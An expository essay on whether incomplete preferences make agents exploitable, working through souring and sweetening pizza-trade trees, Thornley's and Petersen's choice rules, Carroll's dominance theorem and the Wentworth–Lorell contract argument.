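Suppose A− is worth 1.75 to Wentworth and 0.875 to Lorell. Both prefer the whole mushroom pizza to A−, but they disagree about whether A− is better than anchovy, so A− and anchovy are incomparable.

A myopic agent treats each decision as if it were the only one. In the souring tree it has no preference about either swap, so it may make both and lose a slice. In the sweetening tree it may keep its mushroom and miss the pepperoni.

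The agent's preferences allow these losses but do not force them. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* names two kinds of safety. An agent is "unexploitable" if its preferences never force it to take a sure loss. It is "opportunistic" if it also never takes a sure loss, or passes up a sure gain, when its preferences allow it to. Unexploitability alone gives little protection. An agent that tosses a coin whenever it has no preference will end up with A− in one souring tree out of four on average, so after ten trees it has a 94% chance of having lost at least one slice.

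### Gustafsson's argument for completeness

Gustafsson (2022) argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* that rational preferences must be complete. A money-pump argument tries to show that in some possible situation, an otherwise rational agent who breaks some requirement would pay for something it could have kept for free, despite knowing the whole problem in advance. Gustafsson discusses the souring tree, which the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested as a money pump against incomplete preferences.

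The argument assumes that an agent may choose any option if it prefers no other available option. It also assumes Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether an option at a node is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. After the first swap, the agent can reach only B and A−. It prefers neither to the other, so it may take A−. The first swap is also permissible, since it can lead to B, and the agent does not prefer A to B. The agent can therefore lose a slice without choosing irrationally, which suggests that its preferences are at fault.

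One could reply that getting A− after giving up A is a different outcome from just getting A−. Gustafsson answers that two outcomes count as the same if rationality requires indifference between them, and that rationality requires it here.

This argument is important because, as Thornley points out, Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume that preferences are complete. Thornley rejects separability. An agent can remember what it has given up and use this to decide between options that its preferences leave open.

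### Rules for avoiding the losses

Wentworth and Lorell's pair use a veto rule, accepting a swap only for something they strictly prefer. They therefore keep the mushroom in both trees, which is safe in the souring tree but makes them miss the pepperoni in the sweetening tree. *Why Not Subagents?* treats this loss as a reason for agents to complete their preferences. Thornley accepts that the veto rule leads to the loss, but blames the rule rather than the gap in the preferences.

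Thornley's own rule is that an agent that has turned down an option X should never later choose anything it likes less than X. In the souring tree, an agent that has given up the mushroom must refuse A− and keep its anchovy. This resembles the sunk cost fallacy, which is sticking with something because of what one gave up for it. Handfield's *Decisions, History, and Incommensurate Value* discusses this fallacy and status quo bias as strategies for agents with incomplete preferences, since both make choices depend on history.

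Thornley argues that his rule never makes an agent act against a preference if the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which offers are coming and looks ahead. Suppose the agent passes up X and later has to choose between Y and Z. The rule excludes Y because Y is worse than X. If the agent preferred Y to Z, then by transitivity Z would also be worse than X, and an agent that looks ahead would not have passed up X for two worse options. So the agent does not prefer Y to Z, and choosing Z does not go against its preferences.

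Taken literally, the rule does not help in the sweetening tree. An agent that keeps its mushroom at the first offer has not turned anything down earlier, so it does not break the rule. The agent has to look ahead to see that swapping can get it pepperoni.

The proof also assumes that there are no chance moves. Suppose the agent gives up its mushroom pizza for a 90% chance of sausage and a 10% chance of having to choose between a whole cheese pizza and half of one. The gamble is worth at least 3.6 to both Wentworth and Lorell, so they are right to take it. But if they lose, both remaining options are worse than the mushroom, and the literal rule forbids both. To avoid this, a rule has to compare plans instead of the pizzas they happen to lead to.

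Under Thornley's Caprice Rule, which Gillen at first misread, the agent rules out dominated sequences of trades and picks freely among the rest. In the souring tree it rules out swapping twice, and in the sweetening tree it rules out keeping the mushroom. The agent must apply the rule at the start and stick to the sequence it picks. If it applied the rule again after the first swap in the souring tree, only B and A− would be available, and the rule would allow both.

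Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM), builds on a rule for single choices called Strong Maximality. An agent using Strong Maximality

1. removes every option to which it strictly prefers another option on the list, then
2. removes every remaining option that it holds equal to one it has already removed, and repeats this until nothing changes.

Step 2 matters only if preferences are not transitive. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y and is indifferent between Y and Z, but has no view on how X compares with Z. Step 1 removes only Y, and step 2 then removes Z because the agent is indifferent between it and Y. Richard Bradley introduced the rule in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015) and proved that it always leaves at least one option if and only if preferences are Suzumura consistent, meaning that no cycle of "at least as good as" contains a strict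 preference.

Under DSM, a plan *p* is permissible at a node *n* if and only if

- (a) *p* is strongly maximal among the plans available at *n*, and
- (b) no other plan that meets condition (a) was more choiceworthy than *p* at an earlier node.

"More choiceworthy" here means that the other plan was strongly maximal at the earlier node and *p* was not. It cannot mean "preferred", because the agent does not prefer B to A−. After the first swap in the souring tree, B and A− both meet condition (a). But at the start, B was strongly maximal and A− was not, because A is better than A−, so condition (b) rules out A−. In the sweetening tree, condition (a) rules out keeping the mushroom straight away.

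The table shows which outcomes an agent can reach under each rule. The agent has lost if it ends up with A− in the souring tree or A in the sweetening tree.

| Rule | Souring tree | Sweetening tree |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic choice | A, B or A− | A, B or A+ |
| Veto rule | A | A |
| Thornley's rule about options turned down | A or B | A, B or A+ |
| Caprice Rule, applied at the start | A or B | B or A+ |
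| DSM | A or B | B or A+ |

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

A rule for comparing plans does not specify how the agent treats its own future decisions. Decision theorists distinguish three approaches, which are easiest to tell apart using Yudkowsky's example of circular preferences. Suppose someone prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion, and would pay a penny to trade onion for mushroom. They have mushroom and know that a trader will offer pineapple for it, then onion for the pineapple, and finally mushroom for the onion plus a penny.

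A naive agent chooses among all the plans still open to it, takes the first step and then chooses again. It doesn't consider whether it will stick to the plan. It may set out to get onion, but once it has the onion, it will pay a penny to swap it for mushroom.

A sophisticated agent works backwards, predicting its later choices and treating them as fixed. It sees that it would not stop at onion, so swapping pineapple for onion would end with it holding mushroom, at the cost of a penny. It prefers pineapple to mushroom, so it makes the first swap and stops there.

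A resolute agent chooses a plan at the start and follows it. If it planned to stop at onion, it refuses the last swap, even though it would now prefer to swap.

Foresight does not always protect an agent with circular preferences from losing money. In Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments*, a trader first asks the agent for a penny to let it keep its mushroom and end the trading. If the agent refuses, he offers onion, and if it refuses that, he offers pineapple. The agent would accept the last offer because it prefers pineapple to mushroom. Foreseeing this, it would accept the second because it prefers onion to pineapple. The first offer is therefore a choice between paying a penny to keep the mushroom and ending up with onion, and the agent pays. It could have kept the mushroom for free by refusing every offer. By adding more offers, Gustafsson raises the loss to over a million dollars.

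A resolute agent could escape even this by planning to refuse all three offers and then refusing them. Edward McClennen proposed resolute choice in 1990, and Petersen notes that AI alignment researchers discuss an informal version called "updatelessness". *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) accepts that an agent can always achieve an undominated strategy by enforcing the one it judged best at the start, but questions whether this is psychologically feasible. The paper treats the agent as a series of selves, one for each decision, who cooperate by ruling out certain decisions or by obeying earlier selves up to a point. If they cooperate at all, a choice can depend on parts of the tree that the agent can no longer reach, so working backwards can at best partly help to find the solution.

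Being resolute is much easier for an agent whose only problem is a gap in its ranking. In the souring tree, a resolute agent that plans to end up with anchovy has to refuse A−, but it does not prefer A− to anchovy, so it has no temptation to resist.

### Petersen's six propositions

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* gives results for each approach:

| | How the agent chooses | Assumptions | Result |
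|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Myopically, by Strong Maximality | No chance moves; Suzumura consistency | The agent is unexploitable |
| 2 | Naively, by DSM | No chance moves | A plan is permissible at a node exactly when it is still permissible at the next node along it |
| 3 | Naively, by DSM | Material Planning, Preference Stability, plan-independent probabilities | The same, with chance moves |
| 4 | Sophisticatedly, by Strong Maximality | Suzumura consistency | The agent may fail to be opportunistic |
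| 5 | Sophisticatedly, by DSM | No chance moves; Suzumura consistency | The agent reaches an outcome that is strongly maximal in the whole tree |
| 6 | Sophisticatedly, by DSM | Material Planning, Preference Stability | The same as Proposition 3 |

Under Material Planning, a plan specifies what to do after each possible result of a chance move, and its value under each utility function is the probability-weighted average of the values of what follows. Preference Stability means the agent does not change how it ranks two plans as it moves through the tree. Plan-independent probabilities do not depend on the agent's strategy.

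Proposition 1 follows almost directly from Suzumura consistency. An agent can be forced into a loss only if every step follows from its preferences and the last step leaves it with something worse than it started with. Such a sequence would be a cycle containing a strict preference, which Suzumura consistency forbids.

Proposition 2 is the central result. Its proof can be sketched for an agent that has followed DSM so far, in two parts:

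- If a plan *p* is permissible at the start, it is still permissible at the next node along it. All the plans available at that node were also available at the start, and taking alternatives away cannot make *p* worse than what remains. So *p* is still strongly maximal, which is condition (a). No other plan was more choiceworthy at the start, so condition (b) holds too.
- If *p* is permissible at the next node, it was permissible at the start. Suppose it was not. The agent reached this node by following some plan *q* that was permissible at the start, and *q* is still strongly maximal by the first part. But then *q* was more choiceworthy than *p*, so condition (b) rules *p* out, which is a contradiction.

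Repeating this at every node shows that the agent can reach every outcome that is strongly maximal in the whole tree, and no others. It is therefore opportunistic, even if it reconsiders its plan at every step.

The sophisticated agent cannot predict its later choices when several are permissible, so Petersen uses a "splitting procedure" by the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz. The agent makes one copy of the problem for each choice it might make later, solves each copy, and compares the solutions.

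This can go wrong without DSM, as in Proposition 4. Suppose an agent prefers sausage to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom, but has no preference between sausage and mushroom. These preferences violate transitivity but not Suzumura consistency. The agent can take mushroom now or choose between sausage and pepperoni later. Working backwards, it predicts that it would choose sausage, so it compares only sausage with mushroom and may take mushroom, even though it prefers pepperoni and could have had it. An agent that follows DSM avoids this because it compares mushroom with every plan in the tree, including the one that leads to pepperoni.

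Proposition 6 does not assume plan-independent probabilities, so it also covers the second trader who stays home whenever he expects a refusal. Petersen's own example is a version of Newcomb's problem, in which someone predicts the agent's choice and acts on the prediction.

Petersen gives no separate proposition for resolute choice, because a resolute agent never carries out a plan that was worse than another at the start. Petersen's later paper *Dynamic choice without the completeness axiom*, listed on the online philosophy index PhilPeople, looks for the most permissive rule of this kind for agents with transitive preferences.

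The propositions show that an agent with gaps can avoid these losses by following DSM. Whether such an agent then behaves as if its preferences were complete is a separate question.

### Why the agent has to compare whole plans

Propositions 3 and 6 are about complete plans, and the notice-board problem shows why. After a notice, the recursion keeps H (hold on to anchovy) and X (trade on for pepperoni), and after a blank board it also keeps K (keep the mushroom). An agent that decides only after looking at the board might therefore choose H after a notice and K after a blank board, which is strategy HK. Wentworth and Lorell both prefer XX to HK.

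Each day's choice looks fine on its own. The agent never takes a pizza that is worse than one it gave up, and both of its actions belong to undominated strategies (H after a notice is part of HH, and K after a blank board is part of XK). The agent can avoid HK by applying condition (b) to complete plans, including what it would have done if the board had shown something else, or by choosing one of the five undominated strategies before looking at the board and sticking to it.

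Huntley and Troffaes study a property called subtree perfectness, which would make this unnecessary. A rule is subtree perfect if separately solving the part of the tree that starts at a node always gives the same answer as reading off what the acceptable strategies for the whole tree do from that node. This must hold at every node that some acceptable strategy for the whole tree reaches.

Rules for incomplete preferences fail this test in the souring tree. The acceptable outcomes for the whole tree are A and B, so after the first swap the agent should keep B. But solving the second decision on its own allows both B and A−. Even without chance moves, a rule can pass in every tree only if it always picks from the top of some complete ranking. Hammond requires an agent to behave the same way in a subtree whether or not it is part of a larger tree. This result helps explain why he concludes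 that rational preferences must be complete.

The recursion for computing undominated strategies still works without subtree perfectness. Solving the second decision on its own keeps both A− and B, and B is needed for the solution to the whole tree. When the recursion reaches the start of the tree, it compares A− with A and removes A−. The set stored at a node is therefore only an intermediate result, and an agent that treated it as a list of safe actions could still choose A− and lose a slice.

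### The holiday puzzle

*Pick the sugar*, by Seamus Bradley, examines whether an agent's earlier choices can affect what it is rational to do now, using a puzzle by the philosopher Brian Hedden. Someone cannot compare a safari with a scuba diving holiday, and adding $50 to either doesn't change this. On Monday they put $50 in either box A, which holds the safari tickets, or box B, which holds the scuba tickets. On Tuesday they take one of the boxes.

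Suppose they put the money with the safari. On Tuesday they have no preference between the safari with $50 and the scuba holiday without it, so it seems that they may take either. But if they take the scuba holiday, they could have had the same holiday and $50 by putting the money in the other box. Three plausible claims therefore conflict:

- Preferences can be incomplete.
- An option is permissible if the agent prefers no other available option.
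- Taking the box without the money on Tuesday is not permissible.

Thornley's rule applies here, but the veto rule does not, since the person does not start with either holiday. They turned down the scuba holiday with $50 when they put the money in box A, so they should not take the scuba holiday without the $50.

The philosopher Adam Elga objects to this kind of solution. If a person were simply offered a choice between the scuba holiday and the safari with $50, either would be permissible. Elga asks why it should matter that the person created this choice on Monday, if what they can get and what they want are the same. Others object that a plan cannot give someone a reason to act unless it changes their preferences, or that people may face a decision they never planned for.

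Another solution is to adopt one completion on Monday and follow it on Tuesday. Bradley thinks this requires too large a change of mind. It also rules out compromises. Suppose one option is worth 10 on one scale and 0 on another, a second is worth 0 and 10, and a third is worth 4 on both. However we weight the scales, the third is worth 4 and one of the others is worth at least 5, so the third is never best. But the agent prefers neither of the others to the third, and someone might reasonably choose it.

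Bradley rejects the second of the three claims, using a distinction between choosing and picking. We choose when we have a reason to prefer one option, and we pick when we have none but must take something, as when we take one of several identical cans of soup. Bradley argues that when two options are incomparable, some ways of picking are more rational than others, and the agent should pick in a way that fits what it has already done. Putting the money in box A commits the person to taking box A, just as asserting something commits a speaker to its logical consequences. The commitment does not require a conscious plan, so it also covers decisions the person did not foresee.

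Bradley says that this is compatible with separability as long as the principle applies only to choosing. But what the person should do on Tuesday still depends on what they did on Monday, which is what Elga objected to. Bradley also leaves open whether the option that fits is obligatory or only recommended, so the disagreement with Gustafsson is partly about what "rational" covers. A modeller can still have the agent use its history to settle such cases, which avoids the loss without acting against any preference.

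### What the agent has to remember

Thornley's rule and condition (b) of DSM both use information about the past that the agent's current options do not contain, so the model must include more than the current situation. For example, the ten-round problem with five toppings needs at most 255 states before this information is added. To apply Thornley's rule, the agent must also remember which pizzas it has turned down, except those that are worse than another pizza it has turned down. Under the ranking that Wentworth and Lorell share, there are eight possible lists of remembered pizzas, including the empty list, so the model needs at most 2,005 states. This is still a small model, but the increase grows with the number of incomparable outcomes.

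An agent without perfect recall may be unable to apply the rule. Suppose that in the souring tree, the agent starts with mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time, and has forgotten which by the time the second trader offers A−. The rule forbids taking A− if the agent gave up a mushroom pizza to get its anchovy, but allows it if the agent had anchovy all along. Both situations belong to the same information set, so the agent cannot follow a rule that treats them differently. It could avoid breaking the rule by always refusing A−, and it loses nothing by doing so because it does not prefer A− to anchovy.

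Playing safe is not always possible. Suppose that the boxes in the holiday puzzle are closed, and that by Tuesday the person has forgotten where they put the money. There are four strategies:

| Monday: put the $50 with | Tuesday: take | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safari | Safari | Safari and $50 |
| Safari | Scuba | Scuba |
| Scuba | Safari | Safari |
| Scuba | Scuba | Scuba and $50 |

Thornley's rule forbids taking the scuba box if the money is with the safari, and forbids taking the safari box if the money is with the scuba holiday. The person does not know where the money is, so avoiding everything the rule might forbid would mean taking neither box. If they toss a coin on each day, they miss the $50 half the time.

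Only a plan fixed at the start guarantees the money. Someone whose plan is always to put the $50 with the safari and then take the safari does not need to remember what they did on Monday, because they can just follow the plan on Tuesday. But they do need to know the plan on Tuesday. If they chose between the two good plans by tossing a coin on Monday, they would have to remember how it landed, which is just as hard as remembering where they put the money.

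## Testing the claim that undominated agents maximise utility

Someone who always puts the $50 with the safari and then takes the safari behaves just like a person who prefers safaris to scuba diving, although they have no such preference. The slogan in *Why Not Subagents?*, "non-dominated strategy implies utility maximization", suggests that this is true of every agent that avoids dominated strategies. It could mean any of three things:

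- In any single problem, an undominated strategy has the highest expected value of some utility function.
- One utility function does this for all the problems the agent faces.
- The agent has complete preferences.

The claim about a single problem is a theorem for finite problems if the agent can randomise and "undominated" refers to stochastic dominance. The claim about all problems follows only for an agent that plans for all of them in advance. Neither claim implies that the agent has complete preferences.

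### A utility function for a single problem

Carroll (2010), in *An Efficiency Theorem for Incompletely Known Preferences*, proves a result about a planner choosing a lottery for a group of people, knowing only that each person's utility function lies in a certain set. Suppose the planner chooses a lottery, and no other lottery is guaranteed to be at least as good for everyone and better for someone, whatever the true functions are. Then we can assign each person a utility function from their set and a positive weight so that the chosen lottery maximises the weighted sum of their expected utilities.

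Carroll's planner can choose any lottery at all, while an agent in a tree can reach only some lotteries. But the central lemma in Carroll's proof covers this case too. For a single agent with a partial order, it gives the following theorem:

Suppose a tree is finite and the agent can use mixed strategies. If no available strategy stochastically dominates *s*, then *s* maximises expected utility among the available strategies for some utility function *u* such that *u*(*x*) > *u*(*y*) whenever the agent prefers *x* to *y*.

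For stochastic dominance, a short proof is enough:

1. Treat each lottery as a point whose coordinates are the probabilities of the outcomes. A finite tree has finitely many strategies that do not randomise, and a mixed strategy gives a weighted average of their points. The achievable lotteries therefore form a polytope, a solid with flat faces.
2. Let L be the lottery that *s* gives. The directions in which the agent can move from L without leaving the polytope form a cone, C. Because the polytope's faces are flat, C includes its own boundary.
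3. Whenever the agent prefers *x* to *y*, moving probability from *y* to *x* is an improvement. Let D be the set of all such improvements and their weighted averages. By Russell's result about lining up outcomes, a lottery dominates L exactly when some direction in D leads from L to it. No achievable lottery dominates L, and improvements can never cancel out, because the ranking has no cycles. So C and D have no point in common.
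4. Both sets are convex and include their boundaries, and D is also bounded. A hyperplane, which is a flat surface in any number of dimensions, can therefore separate them with a gap on either side. The hyperplane's slope gives a number *u*(*x*) for each outcome such that

Σₓ *u*(*x*)[M(*x*) − L(*x*)] ≤ 0 for every achievable lottery M, and

*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*) > 0 whenever the agent prefers *x* to *y*.

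So no achievable lottery has a higher expected utility than L, and *u* preserves every strict preference. (If the agent is indifferent between some outcomes, we can treat them as one outcome.) Conversely, if a strategy maximises the expected value of such a function, no strategy dominates it, because a dominating strategy would have a higher expected value.

The function *u* ranks every pair of outcomes, so it completes the agent's ranking. Carroll notes that Aumann's corrected Theorem B offers another way to prove the result but relies on similar separation arguments.

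### Which values of anchovy fit which strategy

In the notice-board problem, with mushroom (A) at 0, pepperoni (A+) at 1 and anchovy (B) at *b*, a strategy is again worth *p* + *qb*, where *p* is its chance of pepperoni and *q* its chance of anchovy. The best strategy depends on *b*:

| Value of anchovy | Best strategy | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| *b* ≤ −4 | KK | 0 |
| −4 ≤ *b* ≤ −1/4 | XK | 0.4 + 0.1*b* |
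| −1/4 ≤ *b* ≤ 1 | XX | 0.5 + 0.5*b* |
| *b* ≥ 1 | HH | *b* |

Plotting each lottery as a point (*p*, *q*) shows where these limits come from. The polytope's corners are KK at (0, 0), XK at (0.4, 0.1), XX at (0.5, 0.5) and HH at (0, 1). An improvement replaces mushroom with pepperoni, which raises *p* and leaves *q* unchanged, so the undominated lotteries are those on the edges that run from KK through XK and XX to HH. From KK to XK, *p* rises by 0.4 and *q* by 0.1, so expected utility stays the same if 0.4 + 0.1*b* = 0, which gives *b* = −4. The same calculation gives −1/4 and 1 for the other two edges.

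HX and XH lie on the edge between XX and HH, so they are among the best strategies only when *b* = 1. KX lies inside the polytope, and KH and HK lie on the opposite edge, so these three are never best.

An agent that always keeps its mushroom is therefore maximising a utility function only if getting anchovy instead of mushroom is at least four times as bad for it as getting pepperoni instead of mushroom is good. Wentworth's value for anchovy is −1 and Lorell's is 2, so KK is not the best strategy for either of them or for any value in between. The other five undominated strategies are each best for some value between −1 and 2. This is what Carroll's theorem predicts when the set of possible utility functions is limited to that range.

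### When the theorem fails

The theorem holds only if mixed strategies, which randomise, count as rivals. No pure strategy dominates KX. But KX is worth 0.1 + 0.4*b*, which is at least as much as XX only if *b* ≤ −4, and at least as much as XK only if *b* ≥ 1. No value of *b* meets both conditions, so KX does not maximise any utility function that fits the ranking.

Mixtures matter even when the agent can rank every outcome. Cheng and Börgers (2023), in *Dominance and Optimality*, give an example with three lotteries over money:

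| | $0 | $1 | $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Second lottery | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Third lottery | 4/9 | 1/3 | 2/9 |

Neither the first lottery nor the second dominates the third. But choosing the first with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3 gives each sum with probability 1/3, and this mixture dominates the third lottery. Anyone who prefers more money to less will therefore prefer the first or the second lottery to the third, although which one depends on their attitude to risk.

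The essay *Complete Class* uses a similar case with two possible worlds. One action is worth 2 in both worlds. A second is worth 1 in the first world and 10 in the second, and a third is worth 10 in the first and 1 in the second. Neither alternative is better than the first action in both worlds, but a coin toss between them is worth 5.5 on average in each. Similarly, the compromise option that Seamus Bradley defended is worth 4 on both of the agent's scales, while a coin toss between its alternatives is worth 5 on both. Someone who can randomise and accepts these averages therefore has no reason to choose the compromise.

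The utility function must also be allowed to contain ties. Carroll shows this with an agent that prefers one of two alternatives, though nobody knows which. An even lottery between the two is undominated, but it is best only for a function that values them equally, which would make the agent indifferent. Similarly, in the pizza problem, HX and XH are best only if anchovy and pepperoni are tied.

With infinitely many outcomes, the theorem can fail. In Carroll's example, there is one alternative for every number *x* from 0 to 1, and the agent's utility is *ax* − *bx*² for some unknown positive *a* and *b*. We can think of *x* as the amount of chilli oil on a pizza, where a little is an improvement but too much may ruin it. Having no oil is undominated, because any other amount, or any lottery over amounts, is worse than none for some values of *a* and *b*. But it is never the best choice, because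 a small enough amount of oil is better than none whatever *a* and *b* are.

Finally, the theorem depends on the choice of dominance test. No strategy in the pizza problem statewise dominates KH, but no value of *b* makes KH best. A critic who accepts only statewise dominance can therefore reject even the claim about a single problem.

### Wald's complete class theorem

The theorem belongs to a family of results that began in statistics. Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, considered a statistician who knows the loss from each possible mistake but not the true state of the world. A "Bayes solution" is a procedure that minimises expected loss for some assignment of probabilities to the states. Wald proved that, under weak conditions, for any procedure that is not a Bayes solution, some Bayes solution does at least as well in every state.

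The geometry is the same as in the pizza theorem, but Wald's statistician starts with numerical costs and gets probabilities for the states from the hyperplane, whereas the pizza agent starts with probabilities and gets utilities for the outcomes. *Complete Class* also replaces the possible worlds with people, and the hyperplane then gives a weight to each person. For Wentworth and Lorell, these would be the weights on their own values for the pizzas.

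Cheng and Börgers put many such results in one framework, which covers strategies in games, statistical procedures and lotteries over money. They also show that, with finitely many options and under conditions that the pizza problem meets, an option is the only best one in some situation exactly when no mixture of the other options dominates it or gives the same result. Of the nine pizza strategies, only KK, XK, XX and HH meet this condition. An agent that has not yet settled on a value for anchovy can ignore the other five, because one of these four will be best whatever value it chooses.

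Wald's theorem, sometimes cited as a reason to think that rational agents maximise expected utility, cannot show that preferences must be complete, because its numerical losses already rank every outcome. *Complete Class* sketches how to weaken this starting point by dropping independence and continuity as separate assumptions, but it still begins with a preference ordering for each possible world. Carroll's theorem is more relevant to the dispute because it allows incomplete rankings.

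### A coin toss between two problems

An agent that faces two separate notice-board problems could follow KK in one and HH in the other. Each strategy is undominated in its own problem. But KK is best only if *b* ≤ −4 and HH only if *b* ≥ 1, so no single utility function makes both best.

To check whether the agent has made a mistake, we can combine the two problems in one tree. A fair coin decides which copy of the problem the agent faces, and the agent sees how the coin lands. Compare two plans:

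| | Mushroom (A) | Anchovy (B) | Pepperoni (A+) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KK on heads, HH on tails | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| XX on heads and tails | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Following XX in both copies gives anchovy just as often and pepperoni instead of mushroom, so it stochastically dominates the other plan.

The same thing happens whenever the choices in two problems do not fit a single function. The combined tree is a finite problem, so an undominated plan for it maximises the expected value of some *u*. That value is the average of the expected values on heads and on tails, and the agent can change what it does on heads without affecting tails. So the plan must maximise the expected value of the same *u* on both branches. The argument extends to any finite number of problems if each has a positive probability.

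The test assumes that the agent makes one plan before the coin lands. An agent that first thinks about the problem after seeing heads will find nothing wrong with KK, and one that first thinks about it after seeing tails will find nothing wrong with HH. The test also assumes that mushroom is the same outcome after heads as after tails.

The test also assumes stochastic dominance. If the coin lands heads and the second trader stays at home, KK gives mushroom and XX gives anchovy, which the agent cannot compare. XX therefore doesn't statewise dominate the mixed plan of following KK on heads and HH on tails, and a critic of stochastic dominance could defend that plan. But the test does not assume Independence. Lederman treats stochastic dominance as a separate axiom and proves that it is consistent with Negative Dominance, continuity and a restricted form of Independence. An agent whose preferences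 satisfy these axioms is still subject to the test.

The test also limits how the agent can choose between undominated strategies. If the agent itself tosses the coin to choose between KK and HH, it faces the same lottery as before, which XX dominates. With Wentworth and Lorell's values for lotteries, XX also dominates drawing lots between XK and HH, which is worth −0.35 to Wentworth and 1.3 to Lorell, while XX is worth 0 and 1.5. When the draw counts as part of the plan, the plan is undominated only if all the strategies in the draw are best for the same function, as XX and HH are when *b* = 1.

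If the agent faces both copies one after the other, the case against following KK and then HH no longer depends on stochastic dominance. Suppose the agent keeps both pizzas and does not care which came first. KK followed by HH gives it one mushroom pizza and one anchovy pizza. It could instead follow XX in the first problem, then HH if that gave it pepperoni, or KK if that gave it anchovy. It would always get one anchovy pizza, and the other would be pepperoni half the time and mushroom the other half, so this plan statewise dominates the original.

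But the better plan still doesn't fit a single value for anchovy. An agent following it takes an anchovy pizza in the second problem if it got pepperoni in the first, and refuses one if it already has one. The utility function that fits this plan is defined over pairs of pizzas, like that of someone who wants exactly one anchovy pizza. A utility function for a whole life may therefore be very different from a fixed scale of values that the agent applies to each choice.

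### A contract that fills the gap

Besides claiming that some utility function fits an agent's choices, Wentworth and Lorell argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences has an incentive to fill them. In *Why Not Subagents?*, the two trade under the veto rule but can sign a contract before the offers begin. Wentworth gives up his veto on swapping mushroom for anchovy, and Lorell gives up his on swapping anchovy for pepperoni. Their joint ranking is then complete and runs, from best to worst, sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

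This contract may leave one of them worse off. If the pair have many more chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni than mushroom for anchovy, they will end up with anchovy less often, which is worse for Lorell because he prefers anchovy to pepperoni. To avoid this, they decide at random whether each gives up his veto, with odds that keep the chance of ending up with anchovy the same as before the contract.

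To see how this works in numbers, suppose that the pair start with cheese and get three offers, each equally likely to be any of the five toppings. Their chances of ending up with each pizza are:

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 0.008 | 0.104 | 0.168 | 0.232 | 0.488 |
| Only Wentworth gives his up | 0.008 | 0.056 | 0.224 | 0.224 | 0.488 |
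| Both give theirs up | 0.008 | 0.056 | 0.152 | 0.296 | 0.488 |
| Wentworth gives his up, and Lorell does so with probability 7/9 | 0.008 | 0.056 | 0.168 | 0.280 | 0.488 |

The random contract in the last row moves 0.048 of the probability from mushroom to pepperoni and leaves everything else unchanged. Both men value pepperoni one point more than mushroom, so each gains 0.048 points on average.

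Suitable odds always exist if both kinds of swap can occur. The chance of anchovy rises continuously with the probability that Wentworth gives up his veto, and falls continuously with the probability that Lorell gives up his. If anchovy becomes less likely when both are certain to give up their vetoes, as here, lowering Lorell's probability far enough returns the chance of anchovy to its original level. If anchovy becomes more likely, lowering Wentworth's probability does the same.

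Wentworth and Lorell apply this to what they call strongly incomplete preferences, where an agent prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and a third. They show that preferences without this pattern fit a utility function if options the agent has no preference between can have the same utility. This happens in the other 2/9 of cases in the example, when Lorell keeps his veto. The pair still cannot compare anchovy with pepperoni, but they now prefer both to mushroom, so the two can have the same utility. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that only preferences that fit a utility function are stable, because an agent with any others would want to sign a contract.

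They also point out a weakness in this argument. The pair consider only the pizza on offer when they trade, but they think ahead to all the later offers when they sign the contract. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this combination makes sense if someone else, such as a designer, chooses the preferences in advance, or if evolution or a training process shapes them.

### Thornley's objections and Wentworth's reply

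In the comments on the essay, Thornley replied that the contract improves only on the veto rule. An agent that follows his Caprice Rule, which excludes dominated sequences of trades from the start, already ends up with pepperoni when it can foresee that swapping will lead there, so the contract has no mushroom to replace with pepperoni.

Thornley presents this as a dilemma. An agent that looks ahead can avoid the loss by following the Caprice Rule. An agent that doesn't look ahead may keep its mushroom and miss the pepperoni, but it never learns that it could have had pepperoni, so it has no reason to change its preferences. Thornley compares it to a person who fails to buy a lottery ticket that would have won.

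In the remaining case, which Wentworth and Lorell suggest, a far-sighted designer chooses preferences for a short-sighted agent. Thornley accepts that such a designer may be able to gain by completing the agent's preferences. But this does not show that a capable agent would complete its own preferences, and a designer who wants the gaps could leave them in.

Even a far-sighted designer does not always gain. Thornley describes two problems that the designer thinks equally likely. In one, swapping mushroom for anchovy leads to an offer of pepperoni. In the other, swapping anchovy for mushroom leads to an offer of an improved anchovy pizza. Suppose the agent chooses mushroom over anchovy with probability *p*. It makes the wrong choice in the first problem with probability *p* and in the second with probability 1 − *p*, so its overall chance of following a dominated strategy is

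0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5

The designer cannot change this by making the agent always choose mushroom or always choose anchovy. If the problems have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, always choosing anchovy reduces the chance to 0.4, but only an agent that looks ahead can reduce it to zero. This example is consistent with the theorem about single problems, because a function that values mushroom and anchovy equally, and their improved versions equally, rates every *p* the same.

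Thornley adds that commitments can also help a short-sighted agent with complete preferences. Suppose accepting a damaged pizza leads to a much better one 60% of the time and to nothing otherwise. A designer might commit the agent to accepting the damaged pizza, although it prefers the undamaged one. Thornley suggests that the essay shows the value of commitments for short-sighted agents more than a problem with incomplete preferences.

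Wentworth replied that looking ahead is not enough, because the agent also has to know which trades it will be offered. When the pair decide whether to trade their mushroom for anchovy, they do not yet know whether anyone will offer them pepperoni for the anchovy. He thinks small decision trees are a poor model of the real world because they implicitly give most trades a probability of zero. He also observed that in all of Thornley's examples, the agent is indifferent between keeping its gaps and filling them.

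Thornley answered the point about unknown offers by adding a chance move. Suppose the agent thinks it has an even chance of being offered pepperoni next, and would accept with probability *p*. Swapping then gives it pepperoni with probability 0.5*p* and anchovy otherwise. If the agent prefers this lottery to mushroom, it swaps, and if it prefers mushroom, it doesn't. If it has no preference, neither choice is dominated. The same reasoning works in larger trees, and Petersen's results about avoiding dominated plans don't depend on the size of the tree.

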